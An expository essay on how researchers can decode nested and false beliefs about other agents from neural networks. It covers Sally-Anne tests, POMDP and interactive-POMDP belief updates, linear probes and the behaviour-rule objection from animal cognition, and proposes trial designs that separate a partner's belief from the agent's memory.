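# Decoding Other Agents' Beliefs, Including False Ones, from Multi-Agent Learners

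## Beliefs, false beliefs and probes

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and other mental states to others and to predict their behavior from those states. Psychologists study it in children and animals. AI researchers look for a counterpart in neural networks that learn by watching other agents or acting alongside them. They usually train a decoder on a network's internal state and check whether it can read out what another agent sees, wants or believes. Cases in which the other agent is mistaken are the most informative, and the standard example comes from child psychology.

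### The Sally-Anne test

A child watches a scene with two characters. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is out, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally returns, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for it. The right answer is the basket, because Sally didn't see the move. To get this right, the child has to distinguish where the marble is from where Sally thinks it is. A child who considers only where the marble is will point to the box.

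Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced this design in 1983, using stories in which an object is moved while the main character is away. According to their abstract, reproduced in PsychTable's catalogue entry *Theory of Mind*, none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the original location in both stories, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds. Forgetting explains little of this, since four- to six-year-olds who answered incorrectly had lost track of the object's first location in only about 20% of cases. In 1985, Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified the task for children with autism, creating the version with Sally and Anne. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes that version's two control questions, about where the marble is now and where it was at the start. A child who answers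 both correctly but still says "the box" has followed the story and is wrong only about Sally.

The belief has to be false because a true belief and the world itself lead to the same prediction, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett and others pointed out in 1978. *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) illustrates this with a piece of chocolate. If the chocolate is in the basket and a hungry person is searching for food, an onlooker can expect the person to try the basket simply because the chocolate is there. If the person wrongly believes the chocolate is elsewhere, the onlooker's prediction shows whether the onlooker relied on that belief or on the chocolate's actual location.

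Bloom and German think that psychologists rely too heavily on the false-belief task. Three-year-olds also fail similar puzzles that involve no belief at all, such as saying what an out-of-date photograph depicts, so failure may only mean that a child has trouble setting the present scene aside. Some understanding of other minds also appears well before children pass. In a 1996 experiment by Daniela O'Neill, two-year-olds who wanted a toy from a high shelf named it and pointed to it more often if their parent had not been there when it was put up. Bloom and German do count success as informative, but this part of their argument is harder to apply to neural networks, which get far more practice than any toddler. Mao and colleagues cite an estimate that ToMnet, an early network of this kind, needed 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old infant. With that much training,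 a network could pass by using some regularity in the data that has nothing to do with belief.

### A belief as a probability distribution

Nobody can interview a network about Sally, so researchers need a definition of belief that works without questions and answers. They take it from the theory of planning under uncertainty. In a partially observable decision problem (the technical name is partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP), the world is in some state s that the agent cannot see directly. The agent takes an action a. The world moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s, a, s′), and the agent receives an observation o with probability O(s′, a, o). A reward function R(s, a) fixes what the agent is trying to achieve. The agent's history is the sequence of its actions and observations so far, and its first-order belief is the probability that this history gives to each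 state:

b(s) = P(s | history)

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, show why the history matters with a robot in an office building where many corridors look alike. A robot that reacts only to its latest observation will do the same thing in every corridor that looks the same. It needs memory, but it does not need to store the whole past. A properly computed b is what statisticians call a sufficient statistic: once the agent has it, no further detail of the history would add anything about the current state. After each action and observation, Bayes' rule turns the old belief into the new one:

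b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / P(o | a, b)

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, based on the old belief. Multiplying by O then raises the probability of states that make the observation likely relative to the others, and dividing by the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the method with a game. A player faces two doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. The player can open a door or listen, and a growl seems to come from the correct side 85% of the time. Listening does not move the tiger, so the sum in the formula leaves the old belief as it was. Suppose the player starts at b(left) = 0.5 and hears a growl on the left. The new belief is

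0.85 × 0.5 / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85.

A second growl on the left raises the player's belief that the tiger is there to 0.7225 / 0.745, or about 0.97. The player gains 10 points for finding the prize, loses 100 for finding the tiger and loses 1 for listening. With one decision left, a player whose belief is 0.85 can expect 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points from opening the right-hand door, which is worse than losing 1 by listening. At 0.97, opening that door gains about 6.7 points on average, so the player should open it.

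Sally fits the same scheme. The two states are marble in the basket and marble in the box. She last saw the marble in the basket and observed nothing while she was out. If she allows a 5% chance that somebody moved it during her absence, her belief on returning is b(basket) = 0.95. This belief is false in the sense that most of its probability is on a state other than the actual one, even though she conditioned correctly on her history, which lacks Anne's move. So a false belief does not require bad reasoning, and anyone who wants to reconstruct it has to work out what is missing from the other agent's history.

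### A belief about a partner's belief

The partner is the agent whose belief is in question, whether a teammate, an opponent or an agent under observation. A nested belief is a probability distribution over the partner's belief. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011) formalize this in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* by enlarging the set of states. Agent i keeps a distribution over pairs, each consisting of a state of the world and a model of the partner j. If i treats j as rational, that model (j's "type") contains j's belief b_j, available actions, observation function O_j and reward function R_j, among other items. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that neither agent can observe the other's model, so i has to infer j's.

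In their two-player version of the tiger game, each player hears growls with 85% accuracy. Suppose both players start with a belief of 0.5 that the tiger is on the left, both listen once, and player i hears a growl on the left. Player i's first-order belief in "left" is now 0.85. Player j also heard a growl, but i doesn't know on which side. For i, the probability that j heard it on the left is 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745. So i's nested belief, which is distinct from its first-order belief about the tiger, assigns probability 0.745 to "j's belief in left is 0.85" and 0.255 to "j's belief in left is 0.15".

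The case also shows how a nested belief differs from a prediction of the partner's next action. With one decision left, j's best move is to listen whether j's belief is 0.85 or 0.15, because neither is extreme enough to justify opening a door. An observer can therefore correctly predict that a rational j will listen without knowing which side j favours.

A partner's goal and field of view are also distinct from its beliefs. The goal belongs to R_j, and what the partner can see belongs to O_j. Sally would want her marble and be unable to see the room from outside even if Anne had not moved it. Field of view is easier than the goal to mistake for belief, because anyone who knows what Sally saw, and when, can work out what she thinks. Working it out is still a further step. In Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's update, agent i considers each possible pair of world state and partner model, predicts how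 j will act and what j will then observe, and revises b_j as j would after that observation. For the child watching Sally, the crucial input is that Sally observed nothing while Anne moved the marble. The child has to keep their estimate of Sally's belief unchanged while updating their own belief.

Different fields count orders of belief differently. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call a distribution over states of the world a "0-th level" belief and start nesting at level one. Mao and colleagues follow psychologists in calling Sally-Anne a test of first-order false belief, because the child attributes a single belief to Sally. If b(s) is first-order, as in the definition above, the child's belief about Sally's belief is second-order, and "nested" and "second-order" mean the same thing.

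Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also allow simpler models of a partner, which they call subintentional. These give probabilities for the partner's actions without ascribing beliefs or preferences to it. One example, fictitious play, treats the partner as drawing its actions from a fixed but unknown distribution, which an observer can estimate by counting the partner's past actions. A more powerful example is a finite-state controller, a small machine that moves from one internal state to another as observations arrive. If a network's internal state predicts a partner's actions in this way, without representing what the partner believes, it is a behaviour predictor. Such a predictor can be very accurate, and for many tasks an agent needs nothing more.

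### Reading a network with a probe

A network's internal state at any moment is a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small decoder that researchers train to read one variable from these activations. They run the trained network through many episodes, record its activations h at some layer, and label each recording with the correct value of the variable, such as where the partner believes the marble to be. In a simulated world they can usually supply this label because they built the partner or can reconstruct what it has observed. They then fit the probe on some of the episodes, leaving the network unchanged, and measure the probe's accuracy on the rest. A linear probe computes Wh + c, a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant for each possible answer, and converts the results into probabilities. A belief head, unlike a probe, is part of the network. It is an output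 layer that researchers train on labels to predict beliefs.

Probes are kept small because a large decoder may compute the answer itself from other information in the activations, so that a high score reflects the decoder's work and not the network's. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) credits Hewitt and Liang (2019) with raising this possibility and Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) with confirming it through information theory. In a setting like Sally-Anne, for example, a network might only record who was in the room and where the marble has been. A capable decoder could work out Sally's belief from those records even if the network never combined them. Accuracy also means little without a comparison, so the framework in Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) includes a baseline model and an upper bound alongside the probe. An obvious baseline here is a decoder of the same size that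 receives the network's inputs instead of its activations.

A linear probe that clearly beats its baseline shows only that the information is present in an accessible form, not that it affects what the network does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for analysing networks, warns that activations can contain "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later computation uses. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites work in which probes recovered the correct answer from a language model's internal state even though the model's output was fabricated. A low score is also ambiguous, since the variable may be absent or the probe may be too weak to find it.

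The tiger game illustrates the distinction. Kaelbling and colleagues derive an optimal policy for it that stores no probabilities: keep listening until the growls on one side outnumber those on the other by two, then open the opposite door. The policy only needs to remember the running difference. A linear probe could convert that difference into the exact belief, since a lead of one growl always corresponds to a probability of 0.85 that the tiger is on that side, and a lead of two to 0.97. Here the decoded quantity governs the choice of door. Suppose an engineer adds a second counter that records the same difference but connects to nothing. A probe would score just as well on the second counter, yet erasing it would change no decision. Probing accuracy therefore can't distinguish the two counters. Telling them apart requires an intervention, which means altering one of them and observing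 whether the player's choices change.

When networks model partners, it is similarly uncertain whether the content that researchers decode works as a nested belief or only helps to predict what the partner will do. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) built ToMnet, an observer network that watches another agent and predicts it without acting itself. In one experiment they trained it only to predict behaviour, and they concluded that it had learned implicitly that agents can hold false beliefs. A nested belief could explain correct predictions about a mistaken agent, but a well-trained behaviour predictor might make them without one. In another experiment they trained ToMnet to output the agents' beliefs as well, but such an output doesn't show whether anything else in the network depends on those beliefs. For acting agents, which choose their own actions in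 an environment they share with others, it is also uncertain whether the decoded belief affects those actions.

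## How a nested belief differs from a prediction of behaviour

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's framework for nested beliefs, the interactive POMDP, can also include behaviour predictors, and it shows when a nested belief differs from a behaviour predictor.

### Nested beliefs in an interactive POMDP

An ordinary POMDP does not represent a second agent. If someone else is also opening doors in the tiger game, a player can only treat this as noise in the transition probabilities, for instance by assuming that the other player opens each door with probability 0.1 each turn. That probability stays the same whatever the other player has heard. An interactive POMDP replaces this fixed noise with agent i's probability distribution over pairs (s, m_j), where s is a world state and m_j is a model of the other agent, j. The model contains j's observation history, a function from such histories to action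 probabilities, and a description of how j receives its observations. In a subintentional model the function can be any computable rule, while in an intentional model it follows from j's beliefs and preferences.

If i knows everything about j except its belief, each pair reduces to (s, b_j), and i's nested belief is a joint distribution b_i(s, b_j). Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi rule out "mind control", so i can influence j's belief only by changing something that j then observes. Since b_j changes only through j's observations, i has to account for them to keep its nested belief up to date.

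It does this in two steps, prediction and correction. To predict, i takes each pair (s, b_j), works out which action a_j a rational j would choose with that belief, and combines it with i's own action to find where the world may go next. For each observation o_j that j could then receive, i revises b_j by Bayes' rule, just as j would. To correct the result, i uses its own observation o_i to raise the probability of the pairs that make o_i likely. Together the steps give

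b_i′(s′, b_j′) ∝ Σ b_i(s, b_j) P(a_j | b_j) T(s, a, s′) O_j(s′, a, o_j) O_i(s′, a, o_i)

Here a is the pair of actions (a_i, a_j), and the sum runs over every combination of s, b_j, a_j and o_j for which j's update leads from b_j to b_j′. The sign ∝ means that i still has to rescale the results to add up to one.

In the earlier tiger example, i knows that both players start at 0.5, both listen once, and i hears a growl on the left. The four possible pairs then have these probabilities:

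| Tiger | j's belief in "left" | After prediction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.7225 |
| left | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.1275 |
| right | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.0225 |
| right | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.1275 |

The two rows in which j's belief is 0.85 add up to 0.745, the figure given earlier for i's nested belief. The table also gives the probability that j is leaning towards the wrong door, which is 0.1275 + 0.0225 = 0.15. Player i could not recover this number from separate beliefs about the tiger and about j. Treating the two as independent would give 0.85 × 0.255 + 0.15 × 0.745, or about 0.33. An agent therefore needs the joint distribution to represent how likely its partner is to be mistaken.

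Tracking j's beliefs helps i only when at least three decisions remain. With one decision left, i does no better than a player who treats j as noise. With two, i does better, but only because it takes into account that j is also running out of turns. In an example by Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, i begins a three-decision game knowing nothing about j's belief, then listens and hears one growl and no creaking door. It then predicts that j will listen next with probability 0.966, whereas the noise model's prediction stays at 0.8.

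The partner may also be modelling i, in which case b_j is a distribution over the world and over models of i, which contain i's beliefs about j, and so on. An agent can only approximate the update for such infinitely nested beliefs, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi build the levels from the bottom up. A level-0 belief covers only states of the world, and a level-0 agent treats everyone else as noise. A level-1 belief also covers level-0 models of the partner, a level-2 belief covers level-1 models, and so on. With M models at each level, an agent at level l has to solve on the order of M^l ordinary POMDPs, so ten models and three levels require about a thousand. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, reduce this computation by carrying forward a random sample of beliefs at each level.

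An agent that stops at a finite level may fail to predict a partner who reasons more deeply. But level 1 is enough for the false-belief experiments in this field, because Sally's belief is about a marble and not about anyone's mind.

### What an optimal predictor has to remember

Suppose a partner stands in front of two closed boxes, A and B, one of which holds a prize. The partner opens A if its belief that the prize is in A exceeds 0.5, and otherwise opens B. A partner with a belief of 0.60 and a partner with a belief of 0.95 will both open A, so an observer who only has to predict the next action gains nothing by telling them apart.

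If each partner then sees a cue that is three times as likely when the prize is in B as when it is in A, Bayes' rule divides their odds on A by three. The less confident partner's odds fall from 1.5 to 0.5, a probability of 0.33, and the more confident partner's fall from 19 to 6.33, a probability of 0.86. The less confident partner will now open B, while the other will still open A. An observer who stored only "will open A" for both partners can't predict both choices correctly after the cue, even if the observer saw it too.

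The example generalizes. Two histories of a partner are equivalent if, whatever happens next, they lead to the same probabilities for its later actions. A predictor loses no accuracy by storing only which group of equivalent histories the partner's history belongs to. If it merges histories that are not equivalent, it loses accuracy whenever events occur after which the correct forecasts differ, because it can give only one forecast. So an optimal behaviour predictor has to separate histories that lead to different probabilities for later actions, and it can ignore every other difference between them.

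Researchers in interactive planning use the same idea to save computation. Zeng and Doshi (2014), in *Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams*, call two models of a partner behaviourally equivalent if solving them gives the same plan. They prove that an agent can keep one representative of each group of equivalent models, assign it the group's combined probability, and discard the rest without changing its own plan. Rathnasabapathy, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2006) had already used such groups to reduce an infinite set of partner models to a finite one. Because any member of a group can be the representative, the belief the agent stores may not be the one the partner most probably holds. Decoding it could therefore give a precise probability that is wrong about the partner's belief but still predicts the partner's behaviour perfectly.

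Zeng and Doshi also tried a coarser grouping that merges all models with the same action at the current step. This usually introduces errors, as their tiger example shows. When more decisions remain, a partner who assigns probability 0.01 to the tiger being behind the left door and another who assigns 0.5 will both listen. If each then hears a growl on the right, the first opens the left door and the second listens again. An agent that has merged the two can expect sequences of actions that no version of the partner would carry out.

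How finely a predictor must distinguish a partner's beliefs depends on what the partner may still encounter. If every cue has a strength of 3 to 1, the observer of the two boxes can replace the partner's belief with the number of cues for B, beyond those for A, that it would take to change the partner's choice. That number is one for any belief between 0.5 and 0.75, two up to 0.9, and three up to about 0.96, so partners at 0.60 and 0.70 will always behave the same way given the same cues. If cues can have any strength, however, some cue would lead partners with any two different beliefs to make different choices, so an optimal predictor has to distinguish all beliefs.

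Variety in what partners want has a similar effect. Suppose that some partners gain 1 point for finding the prize, lose 4 for opening the wrong box and can also walk away. They open A only if their belief that it holds the prize exceeds 0.8, so beliefs of 0.60 and 0.95 now lead to different actions without any further cue. In general, an observer needs belief-like distinctions when its partners act repeatedly on evidence of varying strength or have varying stakes, and it has to predict them throughout. It doesn't need them when the partner acts once on a simple rule or when the evidence comes in only one form.

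A trained network may also fall short of optimality. If the cue for B appears in one episode in a thousand and both kinds of partner are equally common, an observer that merges them makes one mistake in two thousand episodes. Training puts little pressure on the network to correct such a rare error. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, lists rare situations among the main reasons to want a theory of mind in machines, along with the ability to explain behaviour as well as predict it. He adds that it is unclear how a theory of mind could make up for missing evidence if the machine must also learn that theory from observation. In the two-box case, it could do so only if the machine had learned from other situations how evidence changes beliefs.

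Even when predicting a partner's behaviour requires a network to distinguish histories that lead the partner to different beliefs, the network could do so without computing those beliefs. It could keep a complete record of what the partner has seen and compute a forecast from it when needed. Histories that lead to different beliefs have different records, because the partner's beliefs depend on what it has seen.

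An acting agent may need to know less about its partner than an observer does, because it only has to choose its own actions well. Pynadath and Marsella (2007), in *Minimal Mental Models*, simulated a school bully who decides whether to pick on a classmate and has to anticipate the teacher's response. The bully started with 66 candidate models of the teacher, which differed in how much she cared about each of three students, and the teacher had 2,401 possible punishment policies. After Pynadath and Marsella merged the models that produced the same policy, four or five were left, depending on the bully's preferences. An agent can even merge models that lead to different behaviour if confusing them does not leave it worse off. They mention one kind of exception, an agent that cares about the other's state of mind for its own sake. A teacher who would prefer to be liked than feared has to distinguish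 students who like her from students who fear her, even if both obey her equally well.

### The behaviour-rule objection

Comparative psychologists have long argued over the same distinction in apes, birds and infants. David Premack and Guy Woodruff, who introduced the term "theory of mind" in 1978, showed a chimpanzee pictures of people struggling with problems, such as a shuttered door. She did reasonably well at picking the picture that suggested a solution, such as a key. As *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* points out, she may simply have associated doors with keys.

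In later experiments, chimpanzees competed for food. Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello put a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee in cages facing each other, with food and two barriers in between. The dominant almost always gets food that both can see, but the subordinate got more when a barrier hid a piece from the dominant. *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding* describes a related result, in which a subordinate that had watched someone hide food preferred to approach it if the dominant had not been watching.

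Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk objected in 2003 that experiments of this kind cannot show that a chimpanzee understands seeing. The subordinate has to judge from visible signs whether the dominant has seen the food, and those signs already predict what the dominant will do. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*, a 2024 study, gives the example of a rule that an animal will approach an item if its eyes are open and its body faces the item. An animal that used this rule would behave just like one that also concluded "she can see it". Derek Penn and Povinelli extended the criticism in 2007, arguing that no existing experiment showed a theory of mind in animals.

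Josef Perner and Ted Ruffman raised a similar doubt about infants in 2005. Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon had just reported that 15-month-olds look longer, as though surprised, when a person with a false belief reaches for where a toy really is. Perner and Ruffman replied that the infants might have learned that people look for things where they last saw them. This rule also gives the right answer in the Sally-Anne test, and a network could learn it from many recorded searches.

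In a passage quoted in *The Social Brain Is Not Enough*, Call and Tomasello deny that chimpanzees merely learn "mindless behavioral rules", although they thought at the time that chimpanzees probably do not understand false beliefs. A later experiment by Christopher Krupenye and colleagues complicated their view on false beliefs. *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks* (Bugnyar, 2017) reports that great apes passed an infant version of the false-belief task, which measures where the subject looks in anticipation. But an ape could also pass by following the rule that people search where they last saw a thing.

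Andrew Whiten offered a more general reply, proposing that an animal represents a mental state if it groups many different causes and effects under one internal code. Suppose five different cues can indicate that a competitor has seen some food, and four different responses are useful when it has. Separate rules would need 20 links from cues to responses. An animal with an internal code for "has seen it" needs nine, five leading into the code and four leading out. Linking a new cue to the code also connects it to all four responses at once. Robert Lurz argued in 2011 that the sceptics had identified a real flaw in existing experiments but that better ones could avoid it, for instance by testing whether an animal anticipates how something looks to another animal when its appearance is misleading.

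Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016), in *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, tested ravens with a cue that was new to them. Ravens hide food and guard it from thieves. When other ravens can watch, they finish hiding it sooner and return less often to improve the hiding place. The researchers first recorded this behaviour with the windows to the next room open and closed. They then taught each bird to find food by looking through a peephole. In the test, the windows were closed, one peephole was open, and a loudspeaker in the empty next room played raven sounds.

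The nine ravens tested finished hiding food faster with a peephole open than with none open (p = 0.012) and returned less often to improve their hiding places (p = 0.024). None had ever watched another raven use a peephole, so none could have learned how thieves behave near one. A rule about gaze could not have helped, because there was no other raven to look at. This is good evidence that the ravens applied what they had learned as observers to the possibility of being observed. Their behaviour did not differ significantly from when others could watch them openly, but this is weaker evidence because the sample was small and one of the comparisons had a p-value of 0.08. The ravens also failed to favour places out of view of the open peephole. The dog study tested whether dogs could use their own experience of unfamiliar barriers as the ravens seemed to use theirs of peepholes, and found that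 they did not.

Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill proposed an intermediate position in 2009. On their account, human adults can reason about beliefs in full, but infants, some animals and adults in a hurry rely on something simpler. A creature with this minimal theory of mind records which objects another individual has encountered and where. If an object moves without the other individual seeing it, the record does not change, and the creature expects that individual to act as if the object were still in its old place. This is enough to pass the Sally-Anne test, so it goes beyond tracking what others can currently see. But the record only links an individual, an object and a place, and does not include how the individual thinks of the object.

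A minimal tracker therefore makes characteristic errors. Suppose the marble is red on one side and blue on the other, and Sally, who doesn't know this, has seen only the red side. She watches the marble roll from behind the basket into the box with its blue side showing, and assumes it is a second marble. If asked for the red marble, she will look in the basket. The minimal tracker predicts that she will look in the box, because it has recorded that she saw the marble go there. Such errors could reveal what a network tracks, but only if an experiment includes situations that provoke them.

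Behaviour alone leaves researchers with the same doubts about artificial agents as about apes. In *What deep learning can tell us about higher cognitive functions like mindreading?*, Aru and Vicente (2018) describe an adaptation of the chimpanzee competition in which a network learned from rewards to play the subordinate. It usually went for the food when the dominant agent could not see it and stayed away when the dominant could. They take this as evidence that reinforcement learning can produce basic perspective-taking, but they also say, more cautiously, that the agent behaves "as if" it took the dominant's view into account. A rule about lines of sight would also explain its behaviour.

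### Five tests for decoded content

Researchers can directly examine and change a network's internal state, which gives them more options than they have with an ape. The formal account and the animal experiments suggest five tests of whether decoded content works as a nested belief. The tests concern observation, updating, goals, separation and decisions.

The observation test follows from the principle that an agent's belief changes only through what it observes. The decoded content should change if the partner sees the marble move and stay the same if the partner misses the move. A behaviour predictor can easily pass this test, because the rule that people search where they last saw an object depends on exactly the same events as Sally's belief. A finite-state controller can also respond to those events.

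For the updating test, the content also has to change by the right amount. After a 3-to-1 cue for box B, a decoded value of 0.60 should become 0.33 and a value of 0.95 should become 0.86. A predictor that only counts cues would get the order right and could match the partner's choices perfectly without storing a difference between 0.60 and 0.70. Graded values that follow Bayes' rule are therefore some evidence against such a predictor, but not conclusive evidence, because a network may retain more detail than its task requires. A stronger version of the test introduces a kind of evidence that partners never acted on in the network's training, like the ravens' peephole, because rules learned from partners' past reactions to specific cues would not cover it.

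The goals test depends on separating what the partner believes from what it wants. *GOMA* (2024), which models a robot helping a person, does this explicitly by making each interactive state a triple of world state, partner's belief and partner's goal. If a partner is 95% confident that the prize is in A, it should open A when it wants the prize and B when it wants to avoid it. The same decoded belief has to support both predictions. A behaviour predictor can pass by learning a separate forecast for each combination of history and goal, which means 50 forecasts for ten kinds of history and five goals. The test becomes much harder for such a predictor if it is tested on combinations left out of training.

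The separation test rules out the mistake of decoding an agent's own belief and taking it for its partner's. When the two have seen the same things, a probe that reads the agent's own belief will also be right about the partner's, so researchers need trials in which they have seen different things to tell which belief they have decoded. An agent that only predicts behaviour could still pass, because predicting where Sally will search requires distinguishing where she last saw the marble from where it is now. For an observer network that always sees the whole scene, the test amounts to separating the partner's belief from the actual state of the world.

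The decisions test checks whether content that has passed the other tests affects what the agent does. Researchers intervene on the content and see whether the agent acts differently. A forecast of the partner's behaviour would pass as readily as a nested belief, because an agent that expects its partner to open A has good reason to take that into account. A failure is also hard to interpret. If every cue has a strength of 3 to 1, for example, changing the partner's decoded belief from 0.60 to 0.70 should have no effect even on a perfectly rational agent, because the partner will act the same at both values.

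A more informative edit would raise the belief from 0.60 to 0.95. If the edit changes a nested belief, the network should still predict A as the partner's next action. After the partner sees the cue for B, the edited network should continue to predict A, whereas the unedited one should switch to B. Editing a stored forecast of the next action would not produce this delayed difference. A predictor that counts the cues needed to change the partner's mind would also produce it, so to rule this out, researchers would have to combine the edit with cues of unfamiliar strength or with a new goal.

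## Separating a partner's belief from the agent's own memory

A probe that correctly decodes a partner's belief may be relying on other information stored in the network: where the object is, where it used to be, or what the agent itself believes. Each of these matches the partner's belief in some situations, so researchers have to design trials in which they differ from it.

### Partners are usually right

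Suppose a partner is right about an object's location in 80% of trials. A probe that reads only where the object is will match the partner's belief in every true-belief trial and in no false-belief trial, and will score 80% overall. Overall accuracy is a weighted average:

overall = 0.8 × (accuracy on true-belief trials) + 0.2 × (accuracy on false-belief trials)

A probe can score 90% overall with 100% on true-belief trials and only 50% on false-belief trials, which is chance when there are two locations. Overall accuracy becomes more misleading as false beliefs get rarer. In ToMnet's false-belief environment, Rabinowitz and colleagues let objects swap places with only a small probability. If partners were wrong in 5% of trials, a probe that decoded the objects' true locations instead of the partners' beliefs would score 95%.

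Researchers therefore need to score false-belief trials separately. *Joint Inference of States, Robot Knowledge, and Human (False-)Beliefs* (2020) describes a robot system that infers where a person thinks an object is, and gives separate results for true beliefs, false beliefs and both together. A score near 0% on false-belief trials shows that a probe is decoding the actual state of the world rather than the partner's belief, while a score near 50% may only reflect guessing.

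Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, found such a pull towards reality in a small language model's answers. The model read a text that mentioned both a cup's true colour and the believed colour, then had to say what colour one character thinks another believes the cup is. It was right 28% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing between the two colours. When the text mentioned only one colour, the model scored 94%, because copying that colour was enough.

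If the partner's belief is true in nearly all of the probe's training trials, the object's actual location predicts nearly all the labels. The probe may then learn to decode that location, even if the network also represents the partner's belief. Researchers should therefore include plenty of false-belief trials in both the probe's training and test sets.

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models*, used matching pairs of stories. In one pair, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces it with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. Each story comes with a statement, such as that the pitcher contains almond milk, and separate labels for whether the statement is true and whether Noor would accept it. Bortoletto and colleagues trained a separate probe on each label,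 as *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) had done earlier. With equal numbers of both versions, a probe that detects only whether the statement is true would get Noor's belief right in only half the stories.

### The remembered location

False-belief trials alone are not enough to separate a partner's belief from the agent's own memory. When Noor misses the swap, she believes what used to be true, so a probe that decodes what the pitcher held at the start will match every one of these false beliefs. In the Sally-Anne test, the control question of where the marble was at the start has the same answer as the question of where Sally will look. An agent that watched the whole scene could therefore answer both by remembering the basket, without representing anything about Sally.

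Most machine versions of the test have the same weakness because, as Mao and colleagues note, they essentially consist of exchanging positions. In *Memory-Augmented Theory of Mind Network* (2023), an observer network watches an actor form a false belief about where some keys are. To recognise the mistake, the observer has to recall where the keys were at the beginning of the episode. A probe that decoded only this memory would look just like one that decoded the actor's belief.

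It helps to include trials in which the partner sees the move, because the partner then no longer believes the object is at the old location. A second move can separate memory from belief within false-belief trials. The object starts at A, moves to B and then to C, and the agent sees both moves. The partner leaves either before the first move or between the two. The object's moves are the same in both versions, and the partner's belief is false in both, but the partner believes the object is at A in the first version and at B in the second.

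| What the probe reads | Partner leaves before the first move (believes A) | Partner leaves between the moves (believes B) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current location | C, wrong | C, wrong | 0% |
| First location | A, right | A, wrong | 50% |
| Previous location | B, wrong | B, right | 50% |
| Partner's belief | A, right | B, right | 100% |

A record of the object alone cannot score above 50%, because it gives the same answer in both versions of a pair. A stricter measure counts a pair as correct only if the probe gets both versions right, so every fixed reading in the table scores zero.

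The places have to change roles from trial to trial. If the object always moved from the same A to the same B, a probe could predict the label from the partner's departure time alone. Randomizing the roles prevents this, but a network could still store the departure time and the object's successive locations separately, without combining them. A linear probe can only add these pieces up, whereas the right answer requires choosing a location based on when the partner left. With three places in every possible order, a linear probe reading the separate pieces can get at most nine trials in twelve right. A larger decoder could get all twelve by combining the pieces itself, which is a reason to keep the probe linear.

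Researchers could also put two partners in the same episode, one who leaves before the first move and one who leaves between the two moves. A probe for the first partner should then decode A, and a probe for the second should decode B, from the same recorded activations. A network may not keep the partners' beliefs separate. *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals* reports results suggesting that infants, too, may sometimes attribute one person's belief to another who has no reason to hold it.

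A partner's belief can also distort the agent's own. *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months But Correct Object Memory* describes infants whose memory of an object's location shifts towards where another person believes it to be. By 18 months, infants looked towards the object's current location whether or not the other person was mistaken. Researchers can check for this distortion by decoding the agent's own belief in the same trials. That belief should remain at C no matter when the partner leaves.

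Even if a network gives separate answers about belief and reality, it may not store them separately. Steele and colleagues gave larger language models texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They found a small part of the activations that held the colour the models gave when asked about Anna's belief. When they replaced that part with the same part from a story with another colour, the answer changed to match. But the replacement also changed answers about the cup's real colour, and this effect was 89–95% as large as the effect on answers about belief. The models chose between Anna's view and reality in a different set of activations, at the point where the question was asked. A probe could therefore have decoded "blue" from the first part without finding anything that marked it as Anna's belief. This result may not apply to agents with recurrent memory,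 because they can't look back at past observations the way language models can look back at the text when a question arrives.

### When the partner did not see the object move

A network could pass all of the designs so far by using Perner and Ruffman's rule that people look for things where they last saw them. The partner who leaves before the first move last saw the object at A, and the one who leaves between the moves last saw it at B. To apply the rule, the network needs a record of what each partner has seen as well as a memory of the object, but it doesn't need to represent beliefs that can change for other reasons. The rule fails when a partner forms its belief from something other than seeing the object.

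Misleading evidence can cause false beliefs. In a familiar test, someone finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes that it contains chocolate. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Ullman changed this test in 2023 by making the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn despite the label. GPT-3.5, a language model that passed the original test, often failed to recognise that the person would no longer believe the label. People can also disregard a label because they already know what is inside. In an example from *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), Jake puts toys in a box and writes "nike shoes" on it himself, so he should still expect toys.

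In a simulated world, researchers could put a copy of the object at a fourth place, D, where the partner can see it. A partner that mistakes the copy for the original will believe the original is at D, while the last-seen rule, applied to the original, still gives A or B. A rule that covers any object that looks like the original would give D too, so the experiment should also include partners that have learned that the object at D is a copy.

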